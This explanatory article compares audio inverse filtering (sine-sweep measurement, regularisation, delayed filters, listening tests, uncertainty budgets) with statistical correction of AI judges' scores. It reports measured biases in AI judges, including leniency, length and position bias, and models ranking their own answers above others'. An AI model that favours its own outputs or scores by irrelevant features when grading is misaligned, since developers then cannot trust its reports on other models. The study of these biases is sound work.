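# Inverse filtering in audio measurement, and whether an AI evaluator's biased scores can be corrected the same way

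## What is distorted in an audio measurement and in an AI evaluator's scores?

Audio engineers use inverse filtering to undo the changes that equipment and rooms make to a sound. They measure how a loudspeaker, for example, alters the signals that pass through it, then compute a filter that does the opposite. AI developers have a problem that looks similar. They increasingly use AI models to grade other models' work, because human graders are too slow and expensive, and the grades are distorted in ways that researchers can measure. A correction might cancel that distortion too, but this depends on conditions that audio equipment often meets and an AI grader may not.

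### Sound through a measurement chain

Suppose someone plays a song through a phone's loudspeaker in a tiled bathroom and records it on a second phone. The recording sounds thin and echoing. The small loudspeaker produced hardly any bass, the tiles reflected the sound repeatedly, and the second phone's microphone picked up some pitches more strongly than others. Engineers call everything between the source and the recorded data (amplifier, loudspeaker, room, microphone, converter) the measurement chain, and say the chain has coloured the signal.

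One way to describe the colouring is the impulse response, which is what comes out of the chain when a single very short click goes in. In the bathroom that is the click followed by a fading train of echoes. Digital audio is a list of numbers, called samples, and each sample acts like a small click, so the output is a sum of overlapping copies of the impulse response. With x for the samples going in, h for the impulse response and y for the samples coming out:

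y[n] = h[0]·x[n] + h[1]·x[n−1] + h[2]·x[n−2] + …

Mathematicians call this operation convolution. If a chain passes the sound unchanged and adds one echo two samples later at half strength, then h = (1, 0, 0.5).

The frequency response H(f) gives the same information in another form. For a steady tone at each frequency f, it gives how much the chain strengthens or weakens the tone (its gain) and how far it shifts the wave in time (its phase). In this form convolution becomes multiplication, Y(f) = H(f)·X(f), so dividing by H(f) might undo the distortion. Engineers state gain in decibels, 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between two amplitudes. Doubling the amplitude adds about 6 decibels, and cutting it to a tenth subtracts 20. If a phone receives 100 Hz and 1,000 Hz tones of equal amplitude but plays the 100 Hz tone at a tenth of the amplitude of the other, its response is 20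 decibels lower at 100 Hz than at 1,000 Hz.

To find H(f), an engineer plays a known signal and compares it with the recording. The usual signal is a tone that glides across the whole frequency range, according to *Impulse Response Measurements with Sine Sweeps*, a tutorial for the acoustics software library pyfar. In the tutorial's set-up, a cable also connects the sound card's output directly to its input, so that the engineer can remove the sound card's effect on the signal and keep only that of the loudspeaker and room. The result gives the shape of the response, but its overall level is arbitrary until someone calibrates the set-up against a known sound pressure.

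All of this assumes that the chain is linear and time-invariant. In a linear chain, the output for two sounds together equals the sum of their separate outputs, and doubling the input doubles the output. A small loudspeaker at full volume is not linear, because it adds tones that the song didn't contain. In a time-invariant chain, the same input gives the same output whenever it is played. Opening the bathroom door is enough to change that output. If the chain meets both conditions, a single H(f) describes what it will do to any sound, including sounds not yet played through it.

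### AI models as judges

A judge is an AI model that receives a task and one or more answers to it and returns an evaluation. Most judges are large language models, which are trained on text and can read and write it. Their evaluations take three forms. The judge may mark an answer, or each item on a checklist, as right or wrong. It may give a graded score, such as 0 to 5 for completeness. Or it may make a pairwise choice, picking the better of two answers, which can be extended to ranking a longer list.

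Developers use the results to decide which model is best at a job. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI judges have become common in medical benchmarks, since people cannot read thousands of test cases for every new model. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes generative judges, which write their verdict as text, from discriminative judges, which output only a number. Developers often use that number as the reward when they train another model, so a distorted score can change the model as well as misreport its quality.

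In the comparison with audio, the answer's real quality corresponds to the source, the judge to the measurement chain, and the score to the recording.

### Random error and bias

A recording has background hiss as well as colouring, and the two respond differently to repetition. If an engineer averages four recordings of the same sweep, the hiss falls by half, because it differs each time and partly cancels. The colouring is identical in all four and stays where it was. A judge's score splits up in the same way:

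score = quality + bias + random error

Averaging k scores shrinks the typical random error by a factor of √k and leaves the bias alone.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that repeated scoring makes an AI judge's score more precise without removing its bias. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese essays written as practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays, at least three times each. A judge's score became highly reproducible with at most two calls. But on the Portuguese essays and three of the four English sets, the averaged scores still differed from the human score by more than a second trained human's score did.

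Some mistakes are hard to classify as either random error or bias. If a judge accepts 7 as the square root of 36 on every call, the mistake is not random, but nothing irrelevant in the answer caused it either. Zhou and colleagues call this a judgment error and reserve the word bias for verdicts that change when something irrelevant to quality changes. A formula can subtract a known bias towards long answers, but it has no such offset to subtract when the judge fails to detect a wrong answer.

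### The main distortions

The simplest bias is severity or leniency, where a judge marks everything too low or too high. On the Portuguese essays, which are marked from 0 to 1,000, Sunkavalli found a gap of 219 points between the harshest and most lenient judges, and eleven of the twelve judges were clearly out of line with the human reference. All twelve had nearly the same correlation with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation ignores any constant shift. Anyone choosing a judge by correlation would therefore miss the gap. The human reference also has weaknesses, since it comes from practice websites that give each essay a single mark. This makes the zero point uncertain, much like the level of an uncalibrated sweep, but it does not affect the gap between judges.

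Severity also varies when AI grades AI instead of students' essays. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve AI agents scored one another's answers, and the agents whose own answers did better tended to give lower marks (a correlation of −0.685). *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) cites clinical studies in which AI scorers were more lenient, giving higher marks than human evaluators did. Judges differ so much that nobody can assume the size of the offset in advance.

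A judge may also compress the scale by crowding its scores towards the middle, a tendency that *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reports from several earlier studies. On a scale from 0 to 10, such a judge might give 4 to an answer that deserves 2 and 6 to one that deserves 8, which shrinks a six-point gap to two. Adding a constant to every score cannot restore that gap. Some of the measured compression may be an artefact of sorting answers by human marks that contain error. The top group then includes some answers that were marked too high, and even a perfect judge would score those lower.

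The best evidence on length and position bias is JudgeBiasBench, a test collection by Zhou and colleagues that covers twelve kinds of bias. They started with pairs of answers in which people had already picked the better one. For the length test, an AI model shortened the better answer and lengthened the worse one without changing the substance of either. A second model then screened the rewritten pairs, and the researchers kept only those where it still agreed with the human preference, so the benchmark itself depends on an AI judge. They ran 18 judges on the pairs before and after the change and measured what share of the correct verdicts became wrong.

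| Test | Least affected judge | Most affected judge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 11.2% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 73.8% (Auto-J-13B) |
| Position | 7.9% (DeepSeek-R1) | 52.8% (GPT-3.5-Turbo) |
| All applicable tests | 10.2% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 42.4% (Prometheus-7B) |

The position test keeps the answers the same and changes only their order. GPT-3.5-Turbo picked the better answer 83.0% of the time when that answer came first, but more than half of those correct verdicts reversed after the swap, so its apparent accuracy came largely from a bias toward the first answer.

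These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about the newest judges. At least for the stronger models, they also reflect instability as well as bias. Across all the tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, and bias towards the planted feature would not explain the second kind of change. Its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. The bias is clear in GPT-3.5-Turbo, which changed 1,087 verdicts from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%.

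Self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour answers that the same model wrote, is harder to pin down, because a good model may rank its own answers first and be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes this complaint about early measurements. Ansari and colleagues got round it by holding the answer fixed. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. For each answer the researchers computed

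self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the author's own judge

If the other models ranked an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it third, the answer would score 2. The average score was 1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight models favoured their own answers.

Other studies found less uniform results. Of the 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three showed no measurable bias either way. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had judges score selections instead of written text, which removed the influence of writing style. Under blind conditions, the self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, whoever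 had made it. Judges may favour prose like their own, which would fit both blind experiments and mean that the bias is towards a style and only indirectly towards an author. Style does not explain all of the bias, since the labels changed scores even when there was no prose to judge.

JudgeBiasBench does not test for the bias reported in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). The study compared short stories by reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, with stories by models without that training. Seven human readers gave the reasoning models 55.2% of their votes. The AI judge, a panel of several model set-ups, preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, or 98.3%. For the two DeepSeek models, the human figure was 42.9% and the judge's was 95.0%, so the readers favored the stories written without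 reasoning training while the judge favored the reasoning model's.

The headline numbers are not quite comparable, since one is based on individual votes and the other on a single pooled verdict per pair. The judge's scoring method also explains some of the gap. It scored each story separately from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and the story with the higher average won. The reasoning models led by only 0.41 points on average, about 0.95 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, models with that lead would win roughly 83% of comparisons on a single quality. Averaging over five qualities keeps the lead but narrows the spread, which raises that share further. Converting graded scores into choices can therefore make a modest bias look like near-unanimity.

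It remains unclear what the judge was responding to. It gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, but the bias also appeared in its scores for the DeepSeek stories, which barely differed in sentence length.

### Four questions to put to a judge

An inverse filter, whose response is roughly 1/H(f), works when the chain meets four conditions. Each of them becomes a question about the judge.

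1. Is the response known? The engineer chooses the test signal, so the input is certain. Nobody can hand a judge an answer of exactly known quality. Researchers use trusted labels instead, usually human verdicts, and these can be poor: the story readers agreed with one another scarcely more than chance would produce (0.070 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).
2. Is it stable? A bathroom keeps its echoes overnight. The company behind a judge can replace the model, and in Sunkavalli's essay study all five changes of version moved the scores, by as much as 133 points out of 1,000.
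3. Is it the same for every input? Linearity lets one sweep stand for all music. The story judge had matched human ratings fairly well on an older set of stories (a correlation of 0.644) before it went so far astray on newer ones.
4. Did the information survive? A filter can lift a faint bass note, but it cannot restore one that the loudspeaker never produced. The story judge gave both stories the same mark for authenticity in 16 of the 60 pairs. If those stories did differ in authenticity, no rule that works from the marks alone can recover which was better.

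## How is an inverse filter built, and when does it fail?

An engineer flattens a loudspeaker's frequency response by measuring it, inverting it and running later sounds through the resulting filter. The measurement is nearly routine. Most failures come from the inversion, or from using the filter where the measurement no longer applies.

### From sweep to filter

Farina (2007), in *Advancements in impulse response measurements by sine sweeps*, describes a widely used procedure.

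1. **Play a sweep.** An exponential sine sweep is a tone whose frequency rises by the same factor every second. For a sweep from f₁ to f₂ that lasts T seconds, x(t) = sin[(2πf₁T/L)·(e^(tL/T) − 1)], where L = ln(f₂/f₁). One of Farina's sweeps runs from 22 Hz to 22 kHz in 15 seconds, so it spends about 1.5 seconds on each octave (each doubling of frequency).
2. **Record it.** The recording runs on for a few seconds after the sweep stops, to catch the last echoes. It contains the sweep smeared by the room, background noise, and any extra tones that the loudspeaker produced.
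3. **Deconvolve.** The chain convolved the sweep with its impulse response h, and deconvolution gets h back. Farina convolves the recording with a time-reversed copy of the sweep. A frequency that the sweep reached after 5 seconds comes 10 seconds into the reversed copy, and one that it reached after 12 seconds comes 3 seconds in. The two times always add up to 15, so every frequency lands at the same instant and the long sweep collapses into a click with its echoes. The reversed copy is quieter at low frequencies, because the sweep lingers there and puts more energy into each hertz.
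4. **Cut away the distortion.** When the sweep passes 500 Hz, a poor loudspeaker adds an overtone at 1,000 Hz. The sweep itself reaches 1,000 Hz only 1.5 seconds later, so deconvolution moves the overtone to a point 1.5 seconds ahead of the true impulse response, where the engineer can trim it off.
5. **Transform.** A fast Fourier transform (FFT), the standard algorithm for splitting a signal into its frequencies, turns h into H(f).
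6. **Invert.** The engineer computes the filter's gain and phase at each frequency and transforms the result back into a list of samples.
7. **Apply.** Convolving any sound with those samples corrects it.

The filter can go before the loudspeaker or after the microphone. A filter before the loudspeaker may overload it at the boosted frequencies, so engineers usually have to turn down the rest of the signal. A filter after the microphone boosts background noise along with the sound. Farina recommends a rough correction before playback and an exact one afterwards.

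### Which part of the response belongs to what

A sweep recorded through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone gives the product of their three responses. If the product has a dip at 3,000 Hz, any of the three could have caused it, and the engineer can't tell which by making more recordings through the same chain. The engineer needs a reference, a part of the set-up whose response is known or can be made negligible.

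The simplest reference is the loopback cable described earlier, which isolates the sound card. For the loudspeaker and microphone, Farina uses an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb nearly all sound. One case involved a small loudspeaker built into a dummy head. An inverse filter computed from its anechoic response made that response close to flat up to about 11,000 Hz. Measurements made with the corrected equipment in an ordinary room would then mainly show the room's acoustics.

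A calibrated microphone is another kind of reference. A laboratory has compared it with a standard and supplies its gain and phase, so the engineer can divide them out. But calibration results usually cover a limited set of frequencies, as Esward, Eichstädt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating dynamic mechanical quantities and their associated uncertainties*. The user has to fit a curve through the points and rely on it for the frequencies in between.

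The engineer also has to choose a target for the corrected response. Engineers often choose a flat one, but the mathematics works for any target. Norcross (2009), in *Evaluation and Alternative Regularization of Audio Equalization Techniques*, writes the target into the equations as a separate term, which equals 1 at every frequency when the target is flat. A small loudspeaker produces almost no deep bass, and boosting the bass would only cause distortion, so a better target falls away at those frequencies. Someone who records an orchestra may want to remove the microphone's colouring but keep the concert hall's. Both are linear changes to the sound, and H(f) does not show which one is an error.

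### Limiting the gain

Plain inversion sets the filter to 1/H(f). This causes trouble where H(f) is close to zero, because the filter's gain becomes enormous. Kirkeby and Nelson (1999) note in *Digital Filter Design for Inversion Problems in Sound Reproduction* that inverting measured data tends to over-boost frequencies just below the highest a digital recording can hold.

The usual remedy is regularisation, a deliberate limit on the gain. Kirkeby, Nelson and colleagues (1996), in *Fast deconvolution of multi-channel systems using regularisation*, published a fast method for systems with several loudspeakers. For a single channel and a flat target it comes down to

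C(f) = H*(f) / (|H(f)|² + ε(f))

C(f) is the inverse filter. H*(f), the complex conjugate of H(f), has the same gain and the opposite phase shift, so the phase shifts cancel when a signal passes through both the chain and the filter. With ε = 0, the formula reduces to 1/H(f). A small positive ε limits the filter's gain where the chain's gain is low, and has little effect where |H(f)|² is much larger than ε.

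In this example, the chain has a gain of 0.5 in one frequency band, 1 in another and 0.01 in a third, and ε is 0.001.

| Gain of the chain | Filter gain, plain inversion | Filter gain, ε = 0.001 | Level after regularised correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.99 | −0.03 dB |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | −0.01 dB |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.1 | −20.8 dB |

The two stronger bands come out almost perfectly flat. The weakest started 40 decibels down and stays about 21 down.

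To see what that sacrifice achieves, suppose the source has an amplitude of 1 in each band and the microphone adds hiss of 0.03 to each. In the weakest band, the microphone picks up a signal of only 0.01. Plain inversion restores that signal to 1 but raises the hiss to 3, enough to drown out the other two bands. With ε at 0.001, the weak band ends up with a signal of 0.09 and hiss of 0.27. Regularisation stops that band's hiss from covering the rest of the sound, but it doesn't make the band's own signal easier to hear, because any filter multiplies the signal and hiss in a band by the same number.

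The filter's gain is at most 1/(2√ε), or about 16 when ε is 0.001. It reaches this maximum where the chain's gain is √ε, or about 0.03. At lower chain gains, the filter's gain falls again, reaching zero in any band that the chain has removed completely. Farina makes ε very small within the sweep's frequency range and much larger outside it, where the recording contains only noise.

In principle there is a best value of ε. The error left in a band consists of missing signal and amplified noise. If S is the power of the source and N the power of the noise, and the phase shifts have already cancelled, the error power is

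(1 − C·H)²·S + C²·N

This is smallest when C = H/(H² + N/S), which is the regularised formula with ε = N/S. In the example N/S is 0.0009, so 0.001 was nearly the best choice. But to use this rule the engineer must know the strength of the source in each band, which is often what the measurement is meant to find. The rule also weighs errors only by their power, unlike human hearing.

Noise can also spoil the measurement of H(f). During one of Farina's sweeps, an object fell on the floor, and the room's estimated reverberation time rose from 2.13 to 2.48 seconds. Silencing that moment of the recording removed only part of the error. Farina removed all of it by instead keeping a narrow band around 2,159 Hz, the frequency the sweep had reached when the object landed. This worked because Farina knew exactly what the input was at that instant.

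### Echoes that need a delay

Some responses have no usable inverse unless the filter can delay its output. The chain from the earlier example, which adds a half-strength echo two samples later and has h = (1, 0, 0.5), needs no such delay. Its inverse is 1, 0, −0.5, 0, 0.25, 0, −0.125 and so on, with terms that shrink towards zero.

Now make the echo stronger than the direct sound, so that h = (0.5, 0, 1). The same calculation gives 2, 0, −4, 0, 8, 0, −16, and the output grows without limit. A stable solution does exist, but it uses samples that come later in the recording:

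x[n] = y[n+2] − 0.5·y[n+4] + 0.25·y[n+6] − …

If the filter delays the sound by six samples, it can use the first three terms. This is called a modelling delay. Stopping at three terms leaves an error of 0.125·x[n+6], which a listener hears as a pre-echo, a faint copy of the sound that arrives six samples early.

A response is minimum phase if it has a stable inverse that needs no such wait, apart from the time the direct sound takes to arrive. Neely and Allen (1979), in *Invertibility of a room impulse response*, asked which rooms qualify. They simulated a small office of about 13 by 11 by 7 feet, with the sound source roughly 5 feet from the microphone, and raised the walls' reflectivity step by step. The response was minimum phase at 36% reflectivity but no longer at 37%. Moving the source and microphone towards the middle of the room lowered the limit to about 33%, and bringing them closer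 together raised it to nearly 40%.

Real office walls have a reflectivity of around 90%. Neely and Allen estimated that the microphone would have to be within about 8 inches of the source for such a room to qualify. In their informal listening tests, speech passed through the simulated room and then the inverse filter sounded identical to the original at 35% reflectivity. At 40%, the filter removed the reverberation but left a background tone like a bell chime, because it corrected the gain at every frequency but could not correct all of the phase.

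Neely and Allen did not consider filters with a delay, which makes a large difference. In *Nonminimum-Phase Equalization and Its Subjective Importance in Room Acoustics*, Radlović and Kennedy (2000) measured a real listening room with the loudspeaker and microphone 3.8 metres apart, and its response was not minimum phase. They flattened the gain with one filter, then corrected the remaining phase shifts with a second, delayed filter. Together, the two filters came close to a perfect correction. They also found that correcting the gain alone can make speech sound worse. A delay matters little for a recording, but it may be too long for a telephone call.

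### What listeners heard

In *Subjective Investigations of Inverse Filtering* (2004), Norcross, Soulodre and Lavoie found that inverse filters sometimes improved the sound and sometimes made it worse.

The researchers measured two studio loudspeakers in an anechoic chamber, from straight ahead and from 45 degrees to the side. One loudspeaker lay on its side, which made its left and right differ, so they measured it from both sides, giving five responses in all. They passed a recording of castanets through each response to imitate the loudspeaker, then through an inverse filter. Ten listeners compared the results with the original over headphones, without knowing which version was which, and graded each from 0 to 5, where 5 meant they heard no difference.

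These were ideal conditions for an inverse filter. The researchers corrected exactly the response they had applied, in a perfectly linear, unchanging simulated chain with no room and no microphone noise to amplify. Any flaw the listeners heard therefore came from the inversion. Castanets are a demanding choice because no other sound masks an echo just before a sharp click.

The scores depended heavily on how the researchers computed the filter. The least-squares method solves directly for the filter samples that bring the corrected impulse response closest to a single click. It scored above 4 on all five responses. The FFT method is faster, but its results varied much more with filters of the same length. On one loudspeaker, the FFT method scored 3.6 and the least-squares method scored 4.7, although both corrected responses looked like perfect clicks on an ordinary plot. On a decibel scale,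 a stray echo was visible 60 decibels below the click with the least-squares method and only 40 decibels below it with the FFT method.

The echo arises because the FFT treats a filter as a fixed-length block that repeats forever. If the inverse rings for longer than the block, the excess wraps round and appears at the wrong time. Longer filters raised the grades for most of the responses. Regularisation can also help, as Kirkeby and colleagues intended, because an inverse with less extreme gains dies away sooner.

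Whether regularisation helped depended on the response. For one loudspeaker heard from straight ahead, the FFT filter without regularisation scored 1.5, worse than no correction, and an ε of 0.01 raised the score to 3.7. From 45 degrees, the same loudspeaker did well without regularisation, and an ε of 0.01 lowered its grade somewhat. In a preliminary test with three listeners, ε values above 0.1 made the sound from 45 degrees worse than it was without correction. *Aspects of Inverse Filtering for Loudspeakers*, a two-page summary by Norcross from 2004, reports that every type of regularisation was better than none, but the separate grades show a benefit only for the sound from straight ahead.

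The two directions differed because the straight-ahead response is almost zero at the very lowest frequencies. Its inverse therefore rings for a long time and wraps round, which regularisation fixes. The 45-degree response didn't have this problem, and the main effect of regularisation there was to spread the click out, so that some of its energy arrived early. Early energy is easier to notice than late energy, because a loud sound can mask a faint one for up to 150 or 200 milliseconds afterwards but only about 15 milliseconds beforehand, and less than that for trained listeners.

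Kirkeby and colleagues, however, had written that the exact value of the setting is "usually not critical". If the best value is 1, they said, anything from 0.2 to 5 will probably give acceptable results. This is compatible with the listening tests, because a filter may tolerate a fivefold error around the best value even though that value fell from about 0.01 to almost nothing when the microphone moved to the side of the same loudspeaker. Kirkeby and colleagues also found their settings by trial and error.

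A computer could do the trials if it had a reliable measure of success. The average squared difference between the corrected sound and the original correlated weakly with listeners' grades, at only 0.10 and 0.33 in the experiments on regularisation and on smoothing. Scores from PEAQ, a standard program that models human hearing, correlated much better, at about 0.85 and 0.75, but Norcross recommends it only as a preliminary check before a listening test. So in these studies somebody had to tune the regularisation by hand for each response and judge the result by ear.

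Smoothing gave more consistent results. The researchers averaged the measured response over third-octave bands before inverting it, which removes the narrow dips that require extreme gains. This raised the average grade and made none of the four responses they tried sound worse.

### Other seats, other volumes, other days

Outside the laboratory, a filter has to work in conditions the sweep did not cover, most often because the listener has moved.

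Suppose a reflection with 90% of the strength of the direct sound reaches the microphone half a wavelength late. The two nearly cancel, leaving a gain of 0.1, so plain inversion multiplies that frequency by 10. At 1,000 Hz, half a wavelength is about 17 centimetres. At a seat where the reflection's detour is that much longer, the two waves add up to a gain of 1.9. The filter still multiplies by 10, so the frequency comes out 19 times too strong, or about 26 decibels. An ε of 0.001 barely helps, lowering the filter's gain only to 9.1. An ε of 0.1 lowers it to 0.9, which leaves the dip in place at the first seat and does little damage at the second. Norcross notes that listeners notice boosts more readily than dips, so the larger ε is better for a room with several seats.

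An inverse filter also cannot correct a loudspeaker's uneven radiation, because it changes the sound in every direction by the same amount. Acousticians often measure rooms with a twelve-sided loudspeaker that is supposed to radiate equally in all directions, but Farina measured three models and found that they radiated unevenly above about 1,000 Hz. Farina judges the resulting errors to be far larger than those that inverse filtering removes.

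Volume matters when the chain is not linear. An inverse filter can rescale the frequencies that went in, but it cannot remove tones that the loudspeaker added. The sweep method keeps those tones out of the measured response, so the filter may look flawless in the measurement while the music still distorts. The filter may even increase the distortion if it boosts the bass of a loudspeaker that is already near its limit.

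A chain whose response changes with level can sometimes be corrected. Esward and colleagues describe a fibre-optic sensor whose response depended on the peak value it was measuring. Correcting it required working out the response at a range of peak values and fitting a curve to link them. This works because the sensor's reading shows roughly how large the signal was, and so which correction to use.

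Rooms also change over time, even when nobody touches anything. Farina compared a single 50-second sweep with the average of fifty one-second sweeps. Averaging reduces noise in a stable chain, but here it made the late echoes, from 100 to 300 milliseconds after the direct sound, too weak at all frequencies above 350 Hz. The error was more than 10 decibels around 5,000 to 6,000 Hz.

The likely cause is slight air movement and temperature changes. A sound that arrives 200 milliseconds late has travelled nearly 70 metres, and warming the air by a third of a degree shifts its arrival by about a tenth of a millisecond. At 5,000 Hz that is half a cycle, so the peaks from one sweep fall on the troughs from another. Each sweep was fairly accurate on its own, but averaging turned their random differences into a bias. Farina recovered most of the loss by averaging in the frequency domain before deconvolving,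 though the single long sweep was still better.

A steady drift does less harm than a random one. When Farina played a sweep from a CD player into a computer, the two devices' clocks ran at slightly different speeds, and the low frequencies appeared 8.5 milliseconds ahead of the high ones. Deconvolving with a sweep 8.5 milliseconds longer than the original realigned them without a new reference measurement and raised the click by more than 12 decibels relative to the noise.

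### Putting an uncertainty on the corrected signal

Measurement scientists treat deconvolution like any other correction for a systematic effect. It removes an error but adds uncertainty, which the final error bar has to include. Esward and colleagues, at the British and German national measurement laboratories, provide software for calculating this uncertainty.

Noise in the recording is the easiest source of uncertainty to handle. With a filter of finite length, each corrected sample is a weighted sum of recorded samples, so its variance follows from theirs by a standard formula. Neighbouring corrected samples share most of their inputs, so their errors are correlated, and the calculation has to include that correlation too.

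The measured response is also uncertain, and this matters most where the chain's gain is low. Suppose the calibration is off by 0.002 in every band. In a band with a true gain of 1, the corrected level is wrong by 0.2%. In a band where the true gain is 0.01 and the laboratory reports 0.012, plain inversion recovers only 83% of the source level. When the uncertainty is hard to calculate with formulas, scientists can draw many plausible responses at random and see how much the result varies. In one test of an accelerometer used to measure sudden shocks, they drew 2,000 combinations of its sensitivity, damping and resonant frequency, simulated the output for each, and compared the real output with the range of simulated outputs.

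Regularisation adds an error that neither calculation shows. In the example with ε at 0.001, the filter returned 9% of the source in the weakest band. If the microphone's hiss there had been only 0.001, the corrected value would have been 0.091 with a noise uncertainty of 0.009, although the true value is 1. Raising ε reduces the noise uncertainty but increases the regularisation error, and repeating the measurement gives the same wrong answer.

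The missing part is (1 − C·H) times the source, so the scientist must know something about the source in advance to put an upper limit on it. If the source's amplitude in the weak band cannot physically exceed 2, the missing part is at most 1.8. If the source has no energy in the bands that the filter suppresses, nothing is missing.

In medical ultrasound, technicians use a hydrophone, an underwater microphone, to check that a scanner's pressure peaks stay within limits that protect the patient. Esward and colleagues correct the hydrophone's response by plain inversion and then remove the highest frequencies, where the inversion has amplified the noise. This also removes any part of the real pressure wave at those frequencies, which can change the measured height of the peak.

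*Uncertainty evaluation of dynamic measurements in line with the GUM* (Elster, Eichstädt and Link) proposes a method that includes the error from imperfect correction, but practitioners have been slower to include it. *On challenges in the uncertainty evaluation for time-dependent measurements* (Eichstädt, Wilkens and colleagues, 2016) examined deconvolution in three applications, including hydrophones, none of which assigned an uncertainty to the effect of regularisation. Two years later, Esward and colleagues said that the error belongs in the uncertainty budget whenever it is significant, but they were still planning to add a simplified way of estimating it to their software.

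## What is the same correction for an evaluator that marks answers right or wrong?

An evaluator that marks each answer right or wrong is the simplest kind to correct. Two error rates can describe it, whereas a loudspeaker has a different gain and phase shift at every frequency. Correcting the evaluator's average score takes one subtraction and one division. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

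### The judge's response

Suppose a judge marks a large batch of answers from one AI system. Let θ be the system's true accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct, and let p be the judged pass rate, the share that the judge marks correct. The judge's sensitivity, q1, is the probability that it passes a correct answer. Its specificity, q0, is the probability that it fails an incorrect one.

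Correct answers make up a share θ of the batch and pass at the rate q1. Incorrect answers make up the other 1 − θ and slip through at the rate 1 − q0. Adding the two groups gives

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)·(1 − q0) = (1 − q0) + J·θ, where J = q1 + q0 − 1

J is Youden's J, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. In the formula, J acts as a gain, so if true accuracy rises by 0.10, the pass rate rises by 0.10 times J. The other term, 1 − q0, is an offset equal to the pass rate of a system that gets every answer wrong.

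People often rate a judge by how often it agrees with human graders, but this measure can be misleading. If 90% of the answers are correct, a judge that passes everything agrees with the humans 90% of the time, yet its J is 0. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that a judge can have any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100% even when its verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth.

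### Inverting the pass rate

Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / J

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to AI judges. One of its running examples is a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so J is 0.6 and p = 0.3 + 0.6θ. The results for two systems with true accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6 would be as follows.

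| | True accuracy | Judged pass rate | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.80 | 0.78 | (0.78 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.80 |
| System B | 0.60 | 0.66 | (0.66 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.60 |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 / 0.6 = 0.20 |

The judge slightly underrates the better system and overrates the worse one by more. At an accuracy of 0.75, the two kinds of error cancel and the pass rate is correct. Subtracting one system's pass rate from the other's cancels the offset, so correcting the gap between them requires only J. The same algebra works for pairwise choices if θ is the share of comparisons in which people prefer one system's answer.

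The formula corrects the average but leaves individual verdicts unchanged. An inverse filter corrects each sample of a recording, but this formula can't be used to identify which of System B's passes were mistakes. The corrected average is enough for comparing systems, but not for judging whether a particular answer is right.

A much weaker judge might have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, so that J is 0.1. Its expected pass rate is 0.50 when every answer is wrong and only 0.60 when every answer is right. If the measured pass rate is off by 0.01, the corrected accuracy is off by 0.1. An inverse filter likewise amplifies hiss tenfold in a frequency band where the chain's gain is 0.1. With 1,000 judged answers, chance alone typically moves the pass rate by about 0.016, which moves the corrected accuracy by about 0.16. The corrected accuracy can fall below 0 or above 1, in which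 case Lee and colleagues set it to 0 or 1.

J is itself an estimate, and for a weak judge the data may not show that it is above zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge the answers of a small model, Gemma 3 12B, to biology questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. The estimate of J was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.25. The resulting Rogan-Gladen interval for Gemma's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 1.

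### The cost of measuring the error rates

An engineer can play another sweep for almost nothing. Measuring q1 and q0 requires a calibration set, a collection of answers with both a judge's verdict and a trusted label. Lee and colleagues include the resulting uncertainty in the confidence interval. With n judged answers, and a calibration set of m1 correct and m0 incorrect answers, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

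[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

The first term comes from the judged answers, the second from the uncertainty in specificity, and the third from the uncertainty in sensitivity. Dividing by J² inflates all three. The published interval also includes slight adjustments for small samples.

Suppose the judge marks 1,000 of System B's answers, and people label 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers for calibration. The uncorrected interval, 0.66 ± 0.03, excludes the true value of 0.60. The corrected interval is 0.60 ± 0.10. About three quarters of the variance of the corrected estimate comes from the calibration sample, so having the judge mark a million answers would narrow the margin only from 0.097 to 0.084.

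The correction can also make a score less accurate, as it does for System A. The raw score of 0.78 is only 0.02 too low, and its typical error, including chance, is also about 0.02. Correction raises the typical error to about 0.05, because noise in the calibration adds more error than the correction removes. Fiedler notes that in 2003 epidemiologists reached the same conclusion about disease surveys. But nobody can tell whether a score is near the harmless point without first estimating q1 and q0.

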